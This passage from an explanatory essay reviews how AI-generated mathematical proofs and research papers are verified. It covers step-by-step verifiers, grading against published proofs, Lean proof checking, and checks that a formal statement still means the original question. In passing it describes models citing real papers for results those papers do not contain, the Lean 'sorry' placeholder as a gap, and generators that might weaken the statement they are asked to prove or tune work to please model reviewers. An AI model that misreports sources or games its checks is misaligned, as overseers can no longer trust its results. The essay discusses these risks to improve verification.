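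Aletheia can also use outside information. Without web search, the model often invented references. Training it to search made this much rarer, but it still cited real papers for results they did not contain. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper that does not include it. The critic therefore needs to check that a source contains the cited result, as well as that it exists. Giving the model Python to check calculations made little difference, probably because it already made few calculation errors.

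### Checking one step at a time

In a polished proof, a false claim can be hard to spot among many sound ones. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tried to find such claims by making the verifier write out the missing detail in every step.

For each step, the verifier lists what it uses from the proof so far, the literature, and the routine rules of logic or algebra. It must support anything from the literature with a precise citation or a proof. If it can fill in the argument, it marks the step as verified. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a misused theorem, and confirm it in a second check. It leaves a step open if it can neither verify nor refute it, and it can split a large step into smaller ones. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects the proof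 after five attempts in a row without progress.

Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged, most of them from FirstProof. Checking each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. The two it missed made false claims look rigorous, in areas where the model had limited knowledge. Checking step by step caught all ten, but failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs.

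In one of those three, the experts assumed that a group was linear, meaning that its members can be written as matrices, because researchers in that field always make this assumption. The general definition does not guarantee linearity. The verifier lacked the convention, so it did not add the assumption and could not complete the proof. A critic this strict could help find gaps, but a loop that rewrites every proof the critic rejects would spend time on arguments that specialists already accept.

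The sample is too small to show that the stricter method is better at catching errors. The two methods differed on only two invalid proofs, and a checker that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

A verifier can also compare a proof with one already known to be correct. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade proofs of 300 results from theoretical computer science papers. The verifier receives the context, the statement to prove and the published proof. It makes four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, and accepts a proof if at least three approve it.

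Its verdicts matched those of human experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. Paparas and colleagues call this set held out, but they describe using the same labelling task to improve the prompt, so accuracy on new proofs may be lower. They also don't report the cheap model's accuracy without the published proofs, which would show how much those proofs help.

A reference proof is the strongest kind of external feedback short of a formal check, but open problems don't have one. The method suits benchmarks and training, where someone has already solved the problem. Even there, a verifier may reject a valid proof that uses a different approach from the published one.

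### Proof checkers and the question they answer

A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid without relying on the model's judgment. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, proofs are written in a formal language, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of how the model produced it. If a proof is rejected, Lean reports what failed, and the generator can use that information in its next attempt. One precaution is to check for the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems connected with the Erdős problems without leaving any such gaps.

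In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote an informal proof for a problem in mathematical physics and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel could guarantee that the result was correct, which neither model could do. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has also resolved long-standing open problems with computer-checked proofs, according to Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians worked on the AlphaProof Nexus paper.

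The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question. Lean can verify that (16 − 4) × 0.75 × 2 = 18, but that equation doesn't answer Christina's question about gift bags. In research mathematics, the difference can be as small as a missing condition or a changed order of "for every" and "there exists".

*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5 writes a proof and another accepts it or points to an error, for a limited number of rounds. The prover then translates the accepted proof into Lean, which checks it, and a person checks that the formal assumptions and conclusion match the original ones. If the person makes no mistake, the formal proof is guaranteed to prove the original statement, but the proof in ordinary language may still contain errors that the translation happened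 to avoid.

The paper reports that the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But it warns readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet, because the partly manual formalisation was taking much longer than expected. Until the formalisation is finished, the figures mainly count answers that the loop accepted.

A formal proof cannot establish that a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro wrote for several Erdős problems and another system formalised in Lean, but some of those problems already had published solutions.

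### When code compiles but means something else

Lean proofs are also computer code, so they offer a measured comparison of an automatic test and a model's review. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a theorem into Lean and then proves it. Lean checks that the translated statement is well formed, and then a model compares it with the original, looking for changes in the assumptions, the conclusion or the objects it covers. If either check finds a problem, the system revises the translation. It finalizes the main statement before starting the proof, so that the generator can't make its task easier by changing the statement.

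On 143 problems from theoretical computer science, nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57–62% kept the intended meaning, depending on the underlying model. A loop that stopped when the code compiled would have accepted many theorems that differed from the originals. The model's review did not catch all of these differences, so its approval is much weaker evidence than Lean's check of the proof. Chen and colleagues found that Turing Agent did substantially better than the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models, but they compared whole systems, so the result does not show how much the review contributed.

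When a benchmark supplied the formal statements, Turing Agent proved about 83% of 248 theorems on the first attempt. It also completed three proofs from a collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. In that collection, 22 of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science had not been fully verified in Lean. One of the three proofs needed about a hundred intermediate results, and Lean checked each one. To split a large proof safely, the system must first prove in Lean that the smaller claims together imply the original one.

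In ordinary software, running tests gives a similar kind of feedback, though tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. In the Reflexion experiment, GPT-4's written reflections on its Rust programs helped only when it also had tests. A loop with both tests and a critic can use the tests to determine whether the program runs as expected and the critic to look for requirements the tests leave out.

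### Research papers scored by another model

Research papers have no equivalent of a test suite, and their quality depends on more than correct proofs. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for applied mathematics that surveys the literature, designs algorithms, proves theorems, runs experiments and writes a paper. An internal loop checks for logical gaps, wrong calculations, hidden assumptions and bounds that could be tighter, and corrects fundamental errors before a human expert sees the work.

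ReasFlow wrote five papers from short prompts and a few references. He et al. gave the same prompts to other research systems and had a language model review all the papers against a list of criteria. ReasFlow received the highest overall scores, and Gemini 3 Pro consistently gave it perfect marks.

The perfect marks show that the papers suited the model reviewers, but not that specialists would rate them as highly. A sound paper and one with a subtle error could both receive the same marks. A system that has removed the faults a model can notice should score well with a model reviewer, even if it leaves the faults that models tend to miss. The earlier experiments on score drift found this kind of gap between model scores and outside ratings.

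The papers contain claims that specialists can check. One claim is that a paper's algorithm for distributed optimisation, in which several computers solve a problem together, is the first to match the known theoretical limit on efficiency for its class of problems. To measure what the internal loop adds, specialists could grade papers that the same model wrote with and without it, using the same amount of computation, without knowing which were which.
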